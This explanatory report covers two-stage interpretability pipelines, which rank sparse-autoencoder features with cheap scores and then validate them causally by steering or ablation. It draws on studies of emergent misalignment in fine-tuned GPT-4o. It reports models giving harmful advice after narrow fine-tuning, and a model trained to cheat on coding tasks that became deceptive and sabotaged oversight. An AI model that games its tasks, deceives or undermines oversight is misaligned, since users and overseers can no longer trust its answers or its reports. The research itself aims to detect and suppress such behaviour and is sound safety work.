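# Two-stage interpretability pipelines: cheap screening of features, costly causal validation

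## What are the two stages, and why separate them?

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A two-stage interpretability pipeline is a way to find the internal parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. A researcher first ranks every candidate part by a score that takes little compute, then alters the network at each of the top candidates in turn and measures whether the behaviour changes. Researchers need both stages because current tools yield hundreds of thousands or millions of candidates, and carefully testing just one can take hundreds of answers from the model.

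In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on about 6,000 questions from one field, such as health or car maintenance, each with a wrong answer. The resulting models gave bad advice well outside that field, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. In the model trained on wrong health advice, something inside now differs from the original GPT-4o and pushes its answers towards harm, and the task is to find out what.

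### Features, and ways of altering them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of several thousand numbers for each token, the activation vector. Single numbers in that list seldom correspond to a single idea, so researchers look for meaningful directions in the whole vector. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that they train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Leaving out a constant term, the sum is

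h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + error

where h is the activation vector and m is the number of entries in the dictionary. Each entry is a feature, also called a latent. The number zᵢ is the activation of feature i on that token, and it is zero for nearly all features. The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, which the feature adds to the sum when it is active. The error is whatever part of h the SAE fails to reproduce.

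Wang and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features, 64 of which are active on any one token. Openly released SAEs are narrower at each layer but often cover every layer. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release for the Qwen models, includes SAEs with 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer. One of those models has 64 layers with about 80,000 features at each, or more than five million candidates in total.

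To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts on which it is most active. Wang and colleagues named one GPT-4o feature the "toxic persona" feature because it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. A name like this is based on co-occurrence, which doesn't show whether the model's later layers use the feature to compute an answer. To test that, a researcher has to intervene by changing the feature's contribution partway through a run of the model and letting the remaining layers process the altered vector.

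Ablation removes an activation's contribution, either by setting the activation to zero (zero ablation) or by replacing it with its average over a large body of text (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find mean ablation slightly more principled because zero generally has no special meaning for an activation. This objection to zero ablation seems weaker for SAE features, which are normally zero.

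Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) run a model on a prompt that names the city Barcelona and leaves the country for the model to fill in, then run it again with Beijing in place of Barcelona. They copy one component's activation from the Beijing run into the Barcelona run and record how much less likely "Spain" becomes. Patching tends to push the model less far from its ordinary states than ablation does, because the replacement value comes from text the model has processed.

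Steering adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation vector while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

The strength α can be positive or negative. In the harmful-advice case, if a researcher has the right feature, steering the misaligned model with a negative α should lower the share of harmful answers, and steering the original GPT-4o with a positive α should raise it. Wang and colleagues look for both effects before they call a feature causally relevant. Ablating a feature that is inactive on a text changes nothing, but a researcher can add its direction to any text. A successful steering test therefore shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but measuring how much the feature contributed to a given answer requires ablation or patching.

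### Screen and validation

The first stage, screening, scores and ranks every candidate feature using little compute. In the second stage, validation, which takes much more compute, the researcher intervenes on one candidate at a time and measures what changes. For the harmful-advice model, a simple screen runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, averages each feature's activation in both, and ranks the features by how much their average rose in the fine-tuned model. To validate a top-ranked feature, the researcher steers with it, samples many completions (the model's replies to prompts), and has a grader count the harmful ones.

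"Model-free" and "model-based" are convenient names for the two kinds of measurement, but they are not settled terms in this literature and are unrelated to the same words in reinforcement learning. A model-free score is computed from stored activations, labels or weights, without intervening in the model. The model may still have had to run once to produce the stored activations. Some model-free scores don't require even that run. For example, Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, compare each decoder direction with the model's output vocabulary, which takes only the weights. A model-based measurement requires a new run of the model under an intervention.

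Papers also use other terms for the stages. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a step that "selects" latents, followed by steering and grading. Kramár and colleagues use the terms "prefiltering" and "verification". Duan (2026) proposes "pre-intervention screening" in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) calls the screening stage "hypothesis generation".

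Other papers apply the label to the feature. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) calls a feature a candidate if it merely correlates with a concept, and a finding once an intervention shifts behaviour in the predicted direction. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics application, calls a feature validated when its association with a concept survives a set of checks and matched controls, and causal only if it also passes intervention tests. In this report, "validation" means those intervention tests.

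Gradient attribution falls between model-free scoring and intervention. It uses forward passes, which run the model from input to output, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate how the output would respond to a small change in any activation. Researchers can use this gradient to estimate the effect of ablating or patching every candidate at once. Kramár and colleagues use two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components the model has. The result is only an estimate because nothing inside the model is changed, and it can be wrong where the model's response is strongly nonlinear. Attribution takes little enough compute to be grouped with the screens, but its aim is closer to validation, since Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, define it as the first-order effect of a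 specified intervention.

### The cost of testing everything

The case for splitting the work is a matter of arithmetic:

total cost = screening cost + k × cost per validation

where k is the number of candidates that go on to validation. As an illustration, take 2 million features and suppose that each validation needs 100 graded completions. Validating every feature would take 200 million completions. Validating the top 100 takes 10,000.

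Generating fewer completions per feature would not make it practical to test every feature. If a steered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, 100 independent completions estimate that rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. With 10 completions, the standard error is about 9.5 points, which is too large to distinguish a modest effect from none, and the full test would still require 20 million completions.

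Real evaluations are similar in size. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search for features behind emergent misalignment on four open models. They sampled 30 answers from each model to each of 8 open-ended questions, and a second language model graded every answer for alignment and coherence. Testing one feature at one steering strength therefore requires 240 graded answers. Their smaller dictionaries hold about 131,000 features, so testing every feature in one of them at a single strength would have required about 31 million graded answers. They steered about 30 features per model, which required about 7,200 answers per strength.

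Testing each feature at several strengths multiplies the computation again, but a strength that does nothing with one feature can make the model produce gibberish with another. Wang and colleagues reduced the computation by validating in two rounds. They steered with 1,000 features at one fixed strength, then tried 15 strengths for the 40 most effective features and kept 10 of them.

When the candidates are single neurons at single token positions, their number grows with the length of the text. Kramár and colleagues put the number at 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. Patching each node requires a separate forward pass for each pair of prompts, so averaging the effect over many pairs multiplies the number of passes.

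Some features need no patching test, because patching a feature that has the same activation on both of an example's inputs changes nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives figures for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with an SAE at each of its 26 layers. The SAEs hold 425,984 features in total, but only about 10,700 to 31,100 of them differ in activation between the two inputs of a given example. Testing those one at a time still takes more than ten thousand forward passes per example. Researchers can't skip inactive features when steering, because adding an inactive feature's direction can still change the output.

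Screening often takes almost no compute by comparison. Presa and de Oliveira score 131,072 features from the weights in seconds on an ordinary processor, and they call validation by steering and a panel of judges "too expensive" for the full set. Duan's screen is one exception. It learns to predict how cleanly a feature will steer from features that have already been steered, so the compute for those interventions counts as part of screening.

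A poor ranking also means that finding the important components takes more compute, though this doesn't show when k is fixed. Kramár and colleagues compare screens by the total number of forward passes, for both estimates and verifications, needed to find the K components with the largest true effects. With a perfect ranking, the researcher would verify exactly K components. If the screen ranks an important component low, the researcher has to verify everything above it first.

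### Precision, recall and rank correlation

Three metrics measure how well a screen agrees with validation. Precision at k is the share of the top k candidates that pass validation. Recall at k is the share of all causal candidates that appear in the top k. Both come from research on search engines, where the natural set to evaluate is the top k documents, according to Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*. Rank correlation compares how the screen and validation order the whole list.

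Here is an invented list of ten features from the harmful-advice search. A feature passes validation if steering with it raises the share of harmful answers by at least 10 percentage points.

| Feature | Rank by screen | Rise in harmful answers (points) | Rank by effect | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 14 | 5 | yes |
| B | 2 | 22 | 2 | yes |
| C | 3 | 12 | 6 | yes |
| D | 4 | 3 | 7 | no |
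| E | 5 | 1 | 9 | no |
| F | 6 | 18 | 3 | yes |
| G | 7 | 2 | 8 | no |
| H | 8 | 0 | 10 | no |
| I | 9 | 31 | 1 | yes |
| J | 10 | 16 | 4 | yes |

With k = 3 the top of the list is A, B and C. All three pass, so precision at 3 is 100%. Six features in the whole list are causal, so recall at 3 is 3 out of 6, or 50%. The usual rank correlation is Spearman's, which for a list of n items without ties is

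ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. It is 1 when the two orders agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. In the table the squared differences add up to 164, and ρ comes to 0.006. The screen has perfect precision at 3 and no overall relation to the true effects, and it puts the strongest feature, I, in ninth place. (Some of that precision is cheap. In a list where six features out of ten are causal, three picked at random would have an average precision of 60%.)

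Now suppose the researcher can validate only A, B and C, and finds rises of 14, 22 and 12 points. These results would be the same if D to J had no effect, but recall at 3 would then be 100% instead of 50%. Validating the top k features measures precision at k but cannot measure recall, because the number of causal features among the untested candidates is unknown. The uncertainty is far larger at realistic scale. Suppose the top 100 of 2 million features all pass. Recall is 100% if they are the only causal features, but 10% if there are 1,000 in total.

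Calculating rank correlation also requires validated features from every part of the list. Duan could calculate it because the 300 features whose steering effects were measured in each of four models came from a broad range of firing frequencies, not from the top of a ranking. But rank correlation gives the order at the bottom of the list as much weight as the order at the top. A screen that sorts the weak features well can therefore have a fairly high correlation even if its top hundred features are poor candidates.

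False positives are also easier to detect than false negatives. Kramár and colleagues consider false positives a minor problem because verification exposes them. False negatives, the causal components that the screen ranks too low, are hard to fix without verifying every component, which is the work the screen was meant to avoid.

Presa and de Oliveira report two features in Llama 3.1 8B that show the asymmetry. They had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how purely the words tied to each feature expressed a target emotion. A feature tied to words about comedy scored 10, but steering with it drifted towards embarrassment in two of three runs. A feature tied to "atmospheric" and "feeling" scored 7 for awe, and steering with it produced awe in all three runs. Three runs per feature is weak evidence, but a cut-off of 8 would have sent the comedy feature on to validation, which would have revealed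 its failure, and discarded the awe feature before anyone could learn that it worked.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge the same risk in OpenAI's search for the features behind harmful advice. The features whose activation rises most after fine-tuning do not necessarily cause the behaviour, so validating only those may miss the most important ones. They therefore ranked the features by attribution instead of activation difference.

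## What can a screen measure without testing each candidate?

Screening scores require different inputs. Some need only the weights of the model and its SAE, many need the features' activations on a set of texts, and attribution also needs a gradient. Each score also rests on an assumption about what makes a feature worth testing, and most of these assumptions don't imply that the feature has a causal effect.

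### Scores from the weights

Decoder crowding measures how close a feature's decoder direction lies to the directions of other features. Duan averages over the K nearest:

crowding(i) = (1/K) Σⱼ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

Here j runs over the K features whose directions have the largest absolute cosine with dᵢ. Researchers who prefer features with low crowding assume that steering with them will cause fewer side effects. To a first approximation, steering with strength α changes a later-layer feature's activation by α(s·dᵢ), where s is the gradient of that activation. A direction that overlaps with many of these gradients will therefore disturb many features. Crowding is only a proxy for this overlap, because it compares decoder directions within one layer.

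Computing crowding takes one large matrix multiplication and no text. A graphics processor can handle the roughly 17 billion ordered pairs in a dictionary of 131,072 features in seconds, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size, so 2.1 million features have about 257 times as many. Crowding is also hard to compare between models. In Duan's samples it averages 0.39 for GPT-2-small and 0.18 for Gemma-2-2B, but part of that gap arises because random directions lie closer to their nearest neighbours in a space with fewer dimensions. GPT-2-small's activation vectors have 768 dimensions and Gemma-2-2B's have 2,304.

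The direct-logit footprint measures a feature's immediate effect on the next token. A model ends by multiplying its last activation vector by an unembedding matrix U, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Each layer adds its output to a running activation vector, so a feature's contribution stays in the sum until the end, and

rᵢ = dᵢU

approximates what one unit of the feature adds directly to each logit. Duan uses the length of rᵢ as a measure of the total effect, and the share of its absolute values held by the top few tokens as a measure of concentration. A large footprint suggests that the feature can change the output, but the formula leaves out everything that later layers do in response to the feature. For a feature in an early layer that may be most of its effect.

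Liu and Deng (2026), in *Beyond Activation Patterns*, use the same product to interpret features without activation data. They apply the model's final normalisation step to dᵢ, multiply by U and take the ten tokens with the highest logits. A feature counts as semantic if the ten tokens are spelled alike, the model represents them with similar vectors, and the logits of the top 100 tokens are concentrated on a few of those tokens. By this definition, an average of 24.0% of features across layers directly predict output tokens in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B.

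That quarter depends largely on the choice of cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median of one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, so half the features at that layer pass each criterion. All three criteria would therefore pass 12.5% of those features if they were unrelated and 50% if they were identical. When Liu and Deng loosened the cut-offs to the 25th percentile, the share in both Gemma models rose to about 50%, and when they tightened them to the 75th, it fell to 10%. The pattern across layers depends less on the cut-offs. At all these settings, semantic features are common in Gemma's early and late layers and scarce in the middle, while in Llama their share rises from near zero to (at the median cut-off) more than 60% in the final layer.

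Liu and Deng then ablated semantic features in 16 layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, testing each feature on a text that activates it strongly. Ablating a semantic feature typically changed the logit of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while ablating a non-semantic feature active at the same position changed that logit by roughly 0.02 to 0.12. This comparison favours the semantic features because the token was always their own. Semantic features also had larger effects on a fairer measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after ablation, with medians of 0.02 to 0.38 against at most 0.005 for the others. Some of this gap may come from activation strength, because Liu and Deng matched the pairs on the length of the decoder direction but not on how active each feature was.

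Features that predict no particular token may still direct attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between positions in a text. An attention head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at that position and earlier ones. Liu and Deng multiply each decoder direction by the next layer's query and key matrices and score every pair of features:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √(d_head)

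where d_head is the length of the query and key vectors. They convert each feature's scores into shares of attention and call it a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys receive more than 95% of its attention. That describes 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. The calculation makes every feature in the dictionary compete for attention, although only a small fraction are ever active together, so these percentages are hard to read as counts of what happens when the model runs.

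Weight-only scores have the advantage of covering features that never appear in the researcher's texts, but none of them depends on the behaviour under study. A researcher looking for the features behind harmful advice could search each feature's top tokens for words about crime or cruelty, but crowding would be the same whether the model gave good or bad advice. A feature's top tokens can also differ from what activates it. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares the meaning of the texts that activate a feature with the meaning of the outputs produced by intervening on it. The two differed for 70.7% of the features with reliable interpretations of both.

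### Scores from stored activations

To link features to a behaviour, the researcher runs the model on relevant texts and records each feature's activation. One forward pass per text produces the activations for every feature, and the researcher can reuse the stored values to compute any number of scores.

The simplest of these is firing frequency, the share of N texts on which the feature is active:

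freq(i) = (1/N) × (number of texts with zᵢ > ε)

where ε is a tiny threshold, 10⁻⁶ in Duan's work. Researchers mostly use frequency to remove candidates before applying another score. Duan drops features that fire almost never or almost always. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) requires at least 10 active samples and a frequency above 0.01%. With fewer than 100,000 samples, the requirement of 10 active ones is the stricter condition.

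How often a feature fires depends on the sampled texts as well as the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tested a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 features per layer. On 10 million tokens of web-style text, cut into 256-token passages, 15% of the features never fired. The share fell to 5% with 1,024-token passages, and to 1% with short passages from a corpus closer to the SAE's training data. A frequency filter can therefore remove a working feature because the sample did not contain its subject.

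Rare firing also makes co-activation scores, which measure how often other features are active when a given feature is, less reliable. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) computes one on 99 prompts but advises caution in interpreting its co-activation statistics because many features never fire on those prompts.

Activation difference does bring in the behaviour. For a comparison of two models on the same prompts it is

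difference(i) = (average zᵢ in the fine-tuned model) − (average zᵢ in the original)

and for a comparison of two sets of texts it is the gap between their averages in one model. It takes one forward pass per prompt in each model. Wang and colleagues averaged the increase over nine models that they had fine-tuned on obviously incorrect answers, although they found that one such model was enough to bring up the most relevant features consistently.

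Vetter and colleagues found that only 7–27% of features shifted at all after fine-tuning, so this screen would leave about 9,000 to 35,000 candidates in a dictionary of 131,000 features. A small fraction of features accounted for most of the total shift. The shifted features mostly concerned the structure of the prompt in early layers and the structure of the output in late layers. Recognisable categories such as sarcasm and manipulation were clearest in the middle layers.

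Some features with large activation differences may not contribute to the new behaviour. Fine-tuning on wrong health advice also trains the model on health, so medical features may rise without causing any of the harm. Comparing against a model fine-tuned on correct answers to the same kind of question would remove some of these features. The raw difference also leaves out the length of the decoder direction dᵢ, although the same rise in zᵢ changes the activation vector more when dᵢ is longer. These lengths are equal in three of the four dictionaries that Duan sampled, but they vary in the one for Llama-3.1-8B, where the raw difference would underrate features with long directions.

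If each answer has a grade, the researcher can correlate activations with it. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, compute the Pearson correlation between a feature's activation and the score y of the model's answer:

rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / √(Var(zᵢ) Var(y))

The score ranges from −1 to 1. The calculation uses activations on the tokens that the model generates, not on the prompt, because steering is meant to change the output. For longer answers, it uses each feature's highest activation. It needs only running totals for each feature, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of answers. Unlike activation difference, this method requires grading the answers.

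A high correlation can arise by chance when a screen searches many features. Cho and colleagues report 108 samples for HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and they search about 426,000 features in Gemma-2 2B. If none of those features were related to refusal, the highest correlation would still be about 0.4, assuming independent and normally distributed activations. Even a correlation that holds on new samples may be spurious, as Cho and colleagues note, because a feature can occur alongside success without causing it.

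Mutual information is an alternative that also detects relationships that do not follow a straight line. It measures how much knowing the feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the behaviour label Y:

I(Zᵢ; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Zᵢ)

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes a selection rule that goes with it. The researcher sorts the features by mutual information and keeps adding from the top until the selected ones hold a chosen share of the total, so the number that go on to validation depends on how concentrated the scores are. Unlike a correlation, mutual information has no sign. A feature that is active only when the behaviour is absent can score as high as one that accompanies it. According to Cho and colleagues, it also requires storing large numbers of activations.

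AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a feature separates two sets of texts. It equals the probability that the feature is more active on a random text from the first set than on a random text from the second, with ties counted as half:

AUROC(i) = P(zᵢ⁺ > zᵢ⁻) + ½ P(zᵢ⁺ = zᵢ⁻)

An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Wang and colleagues used the peak activation of their toxic persona feature to pick out "persona jailbreaks", prompts that try to make a model drop its restrictions by giving it a new character. The AUROC was 0.96 against ordinary instructions and 0.93 against other kinds of jailbreak. A researcher who chooses an easy comparison set will get many high scores.

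Ties make AUROC a poor screen for rare features. Suppose a feature fires on 10% of the harmful answers and on none of the harmless ones. In 90% of the comparisons between a harmful and a harmless answer, the two tie at zero. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is only 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, even though the feature fires only on harmful answers. Activation difference could still rank the feature near the top if it fires strongly.

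All of these scores measure association, and the highest-scoring features aren't necessarily the best ones to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing features only by their statistical scores is suboptimal.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* also accounts for whether a feature's direction matters. It multiplies the feature's average activation by how well its decoder direction aligns with the weights of a probe, a simple linear predictor trained on the model's activation vectors. A feature therefore needs both high activation and good alignment to score well. But the probe is separate from the model, so a direction that affects the probe's prediction may have no effect on the model's answer. Attribution also multiplies activation by sensitivity to the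 feature's direction, but it computes that sensitivity from the model itself.

### Attribution from a gradient

Dupre la Tour and Mossing derive attribution from mean ablation. Let L be the model's loss on a completion, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that completion after a certain prompt. A lower loss means a more probable completion. Let a be the activation vector on one token of the prompt, ā the average activation vector over a large body of text, and d a feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The projection a·d is the amount of a that lies along d. Mean ablation replaces it with the average amount, ā·d, and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

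a′ = a − ((a − ā)·d) d

The exact effect of removing a feature is L(a′) − L(a), which is positive if the removal makes the completion less likely. Measuring it for every feature in OpenAI's dictionary would take about two million forward passes.

A first-order Taylor expansion avoids those passes by treating the loss as a straight line near a:

L(a′) ≈ L(a) + g·(a′ − a)

where g is the gradient, the vector that gives the rate at which L changes with each number in a. Substituting the expression for a′ gives

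L(a′) − L(a) ≈ −(g·d) ((a − ā)·d)

The right-hand side is the attribution. It is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant as the projection moves from a·d to ā·d.

The factor g·d measures how sensitive the loss is to the feature. If it is negative, adding more of the direction makes the completion more likely. The factor (a − ā)·d measures how much more of the direction is present on this token than on average. The minus sign is there because ablation removes that excess. The attribution estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature were removed, so it is positive for a feature that is unusually active and makes the completion more likely.

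The gradient g is the same for every feature, so after one forward and one backward pass per completion, each feature requires only two dot products per token. The method also uses only one model, whereas computing an activation difference between models requires the original as well.

Using the projection a·d is simpler because it skips the SAE's own calculation of whether the feature is active. But other features whose directions overlap with d also add to a·d. Where many features in the dictionary have similar directions, the screen can therefore credit a feature with its neighbours' activity.

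To narrow the score to a behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample two completions of the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and subtract their attributions. The activations on the prompt are identical in both cases, so the difference is

Δ-attribution = −((g₁ − g₂)·d) ((a − ā)·d)

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for the completion with the behaviour and the one without. Anything that makes both completions equally likely cancels out. They average this over the tokens of the prompt and then over pairs of completions, with 35 pairs for harmful advice and 148 for a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They recommend completions that the model itself has produced, since the aim is to explain what the model did.

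A screen could also rank features by the gradient alone, using −(g·d). This would find features that could make the completion more likely, whether or not they are active on the prompt. Attribution also requires features to be active, so it finds those that did contribute, to the extent that the straight-line estimate is accurate. By the same Taylor expansion, steering with strength α changes the loss by about α(g·d), so the gradient predicts the effect of a small steering intervention, while attribution predicts the effect of ablation. A feature that fails Dupre la Tour and Mossing's steering test may therefore still have contributed to the original answers.

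### An example where the scores disagree

This example uses three invented features in the model trained on wrong health advice. For simplicity, we assume that each feature's activation gap is the same whether the researcher measures it against the original model or against the average ā.

| Feature | Activation gap | g·d | Gradient score, −(g·d) | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
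| B | 0.5 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −6 | 6 | 0 |

Feature A might represent medical vocabulary. It is far more active after fine-tuning, but changing it slightly has no effect on the harmful completion, so its attribution is −(0 × 5) = 0. Feature B might represent contempt for the user. Its activation rose by only 0.5, but the completion is sensitive to it, so its attribution is −(−2 × 0.5) = 1. If the estimate is right, ablating B raises the loss by 1, which cuts the probability of the harmful completion to about 37% of what it was. Feature C might represent villains in fiction. It is no more active than usual, so it contributed nothing here, but steering with it at a strength of 0.5 should lower the loss by about 3.

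Activation difference ranks A first, the gradient ranks C first and attribution ranks B first. If the researcher can validate only one feature, the choice of score determines which one.

| Score | Data needed | Model runs needed | What a high value does not show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder crowding | SAE weights | None | That steering will in fact disturb the neighbouring features |
| Direct-logit footprint | SAE and unembedding weights | None | What later layers do with the feature |
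| Token coherence (weight-based interpretation) | SAE, unembedding and token-embedding weights | None | That the feature is active in, or relevant to, the behaviour |
| Firing frequency | A sample of texts | One forward pass per text | That the feature affects the output |
| Activation difference | Prompts and two models, or two sets of texts | One forward pass per text in each model | That the behaviour depends on the feature |
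| Correlation or mutual information | Graded answers | Generation of each answer | That the feature produces the outcome and doesn't merely accompany it |
| AUROC | Two labelled sets of texts | One forward pass per text | That the model uses the distinction |
| Gradient alone | Prompts with completions | One forward and one backward pass per completion | That the feature was active |
| Attribution | Prompts with completions, and average activations | One forward and one backward pass per completion, plus forward passes for the averages | That actual ablation would have the estimated effect |

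## Do features that track a behaviour also cause it?

Some features that track a behaviour also cause it, but in the open models where researchers have counted, most do not. Researchers have found individual features with large effects by fine-tuning a model until it behaves badly and looking for features whose activation has changed. They have found almost none by searching a single model for features whose activation correlates with correct answers.

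### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before chat training. They applied it to the chat model before and after harmful fine-tuning. They measured misalignment with 44 prompts, one of which asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded each answer from 1 to 5 for malicious content, and the misalignment score is the share of answers graded 4 or 5.

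| Step | Features left | How Wang and colleagues chose them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full SAE | 2.1 million | (all features) |
| Screen | 1,000 | Largest rise in average activation on the 44 prompts |
| First round of steering | 40 | Strongest misalignment at a fixed strength of 0.4 |
| Second round of steering | 10 | Strongest misalignment at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent |

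The unit of strength is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer. The 40 and the 10 are the strongest features from each round, not all the features that passed a fixed test. The other 990 may include weaker causes, so 10 out of 1,000 doesn't measure the screen's precision.

The most effective feature was the toxic persona feature, which had ranked tenth in the screen. When Wang and colleagues added its direction to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character, asking for unlimited control over everyone's lives when offered one wish. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in the feature's activation after fine-tuning also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the advice and code datasets.

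Rank within the top 1,000 was somewhat predictive of a feature's effect. The next three strongest features, all to do with sarcasm, ranked 31, 55 and 89, and the remaining six ranked between 249 and 573. The ten strongest features had an average rank of 229, compared with about 500 expected for ten picked at random from the top 1,000. But a researcher who validated only the top 100 would have found four of the ten.

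The ranking also depends on the prompts. Wang and colleagues repeated it on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 test prompts, as an auditor would have to do if nobody had yet noticed the bad behaviour. The four strongest features stayed in the top 75. A feature for sarcastic advice on "what not to do" fell from 340th to 795th, and two features related to fiction and first-person narrative dropped out of the top 1,000. Under the second ranking, eight of the ten features would therefore have gone on to validation. This comparison is the study's closest measure of what a screen misses, though it leaves out any features that both rankings missed.

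The toxic persona feature can become more active without the model giving misaligned answers. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the feature's activation had risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning, since the score rose once they added more harmful data. A researcher can therefore find a cause of the behaviour near the top of the ranking in a model that doesn't yet show it.

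Whether a feature appears to cause misbehaviour depends on which outcome the researcher measures. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Wang and colleagues also applied the procedure to a version of GPT-4o that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive. Its top 100 features included one for deception and one for descriptions of crimes. Steering with either increased all three problems they measured: false claims about using tools, sabotage of oversight and invented facts. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased only the last two.

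### Features whose activation fell

Ranking features by their increase in activation puts the feature whose activation fell most in last place, about 2.1 million places from the top. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, covers the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. It tested whether adding a feature's direction back, again at a strength of 0.4, would make the misaligned models behave well.

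Adding the directions of several features reduced misalignment, and the most effective feature was the one whose activation had fallen most. Adding its direction brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas the other successful features made answers less coherent. In chat data, this feature is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, and it is more active when the model writes as the assistant than as the user. OpenAI therefore calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Several of the others relate to giving advice or answering questions.

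The ten strongest features in this group had an average rank of 347, and two of them ranked 860th and 950th. In the search among rising features, by contrast, none of the ten strongest ranked below 573rd. Useful features therefore showed little sign of running out at the cut-off of 1,000, and some probably lie beyond it.

When OpenAI subtracted the restoring features from the original GPT-4o, many had only a limited ability to make it misaligned. Wang and colleagues count a feature as causally relevant only if it has an effect in both directions, so they would have excluded such features even if the screen had found them. OpenAI suggests that the toxic and sarcastic features drive misalignment, while the helpful ones protect against it. It is also possible that several features can each keep the original model's answers helpful, so removing one has little effect while the others remain.

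### Attribution against activation difference

Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI next tested whether attribution would produce a better list of features than activation difference for two behaviours, broad misalignment and the undesirable validation of users' beliefs. For each behaviour, they made one list of the 100 features with the largest attribution difference, and another of the 100 features with the largest activation difference between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then steered with the features on both lists and graded the resulting completions.

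More features on the attribution list worked when steered, for both behaviours and in both directions. The average change in behaviour was also larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not state how many features succeeded on either list, so it is unclear how much more precise attribution was.

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. Steering an aligned model with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest increases from any feature on either list. The 53% must mean percentage points, because the aligned model showed no misaligned behaviour before steering. The feature is most active on long political arguments, and its direction promotes words such as "outrage" and "screaming". Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature and were surprised that it could produce two behaviours that seem so different.

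The two screens differed in their data as well as their scores. The attribution screen used labelled completions, while the activation screen used a second model but no information about which completions were bad. Part of attribution's advantage may therefore come from the labels. A closer comparison would rank features by the correlation between their activation and the grade, on the same completions from the same model.

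The steering test may also favour attribution, because the gradient in the attribution formula predicts the effect of a small amount of steering. A feature can therefore score well on attribution and steer well without having contributed much to the original answers. However, attribution also did better when Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered the separate aligned model, which had supplied none of the attribution data, so it is less likely that the screen had found only quirks of one model.

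Stopping at 100 features could also put activation difference at a disadvantage. In Wang and colleagues' search, six of the ten strongest features ranked between 249th and 573rd. The December comparison shows which list is better for a researcher who can validate 100 features. With enough compute to validate 1,000, a researcher might see a smaller gap, or might use the activation screen to find strong features that the attribution screen ranked low.

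The recall of both screens is unknown. Together the two lists contain at most 200 of roughly 2 million features, or 0.01%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with random features to find the typical range of their effects, but that gives little information about rare features with strong effects. A feature with a stronger effect than the provocative one could be missing from both lists.

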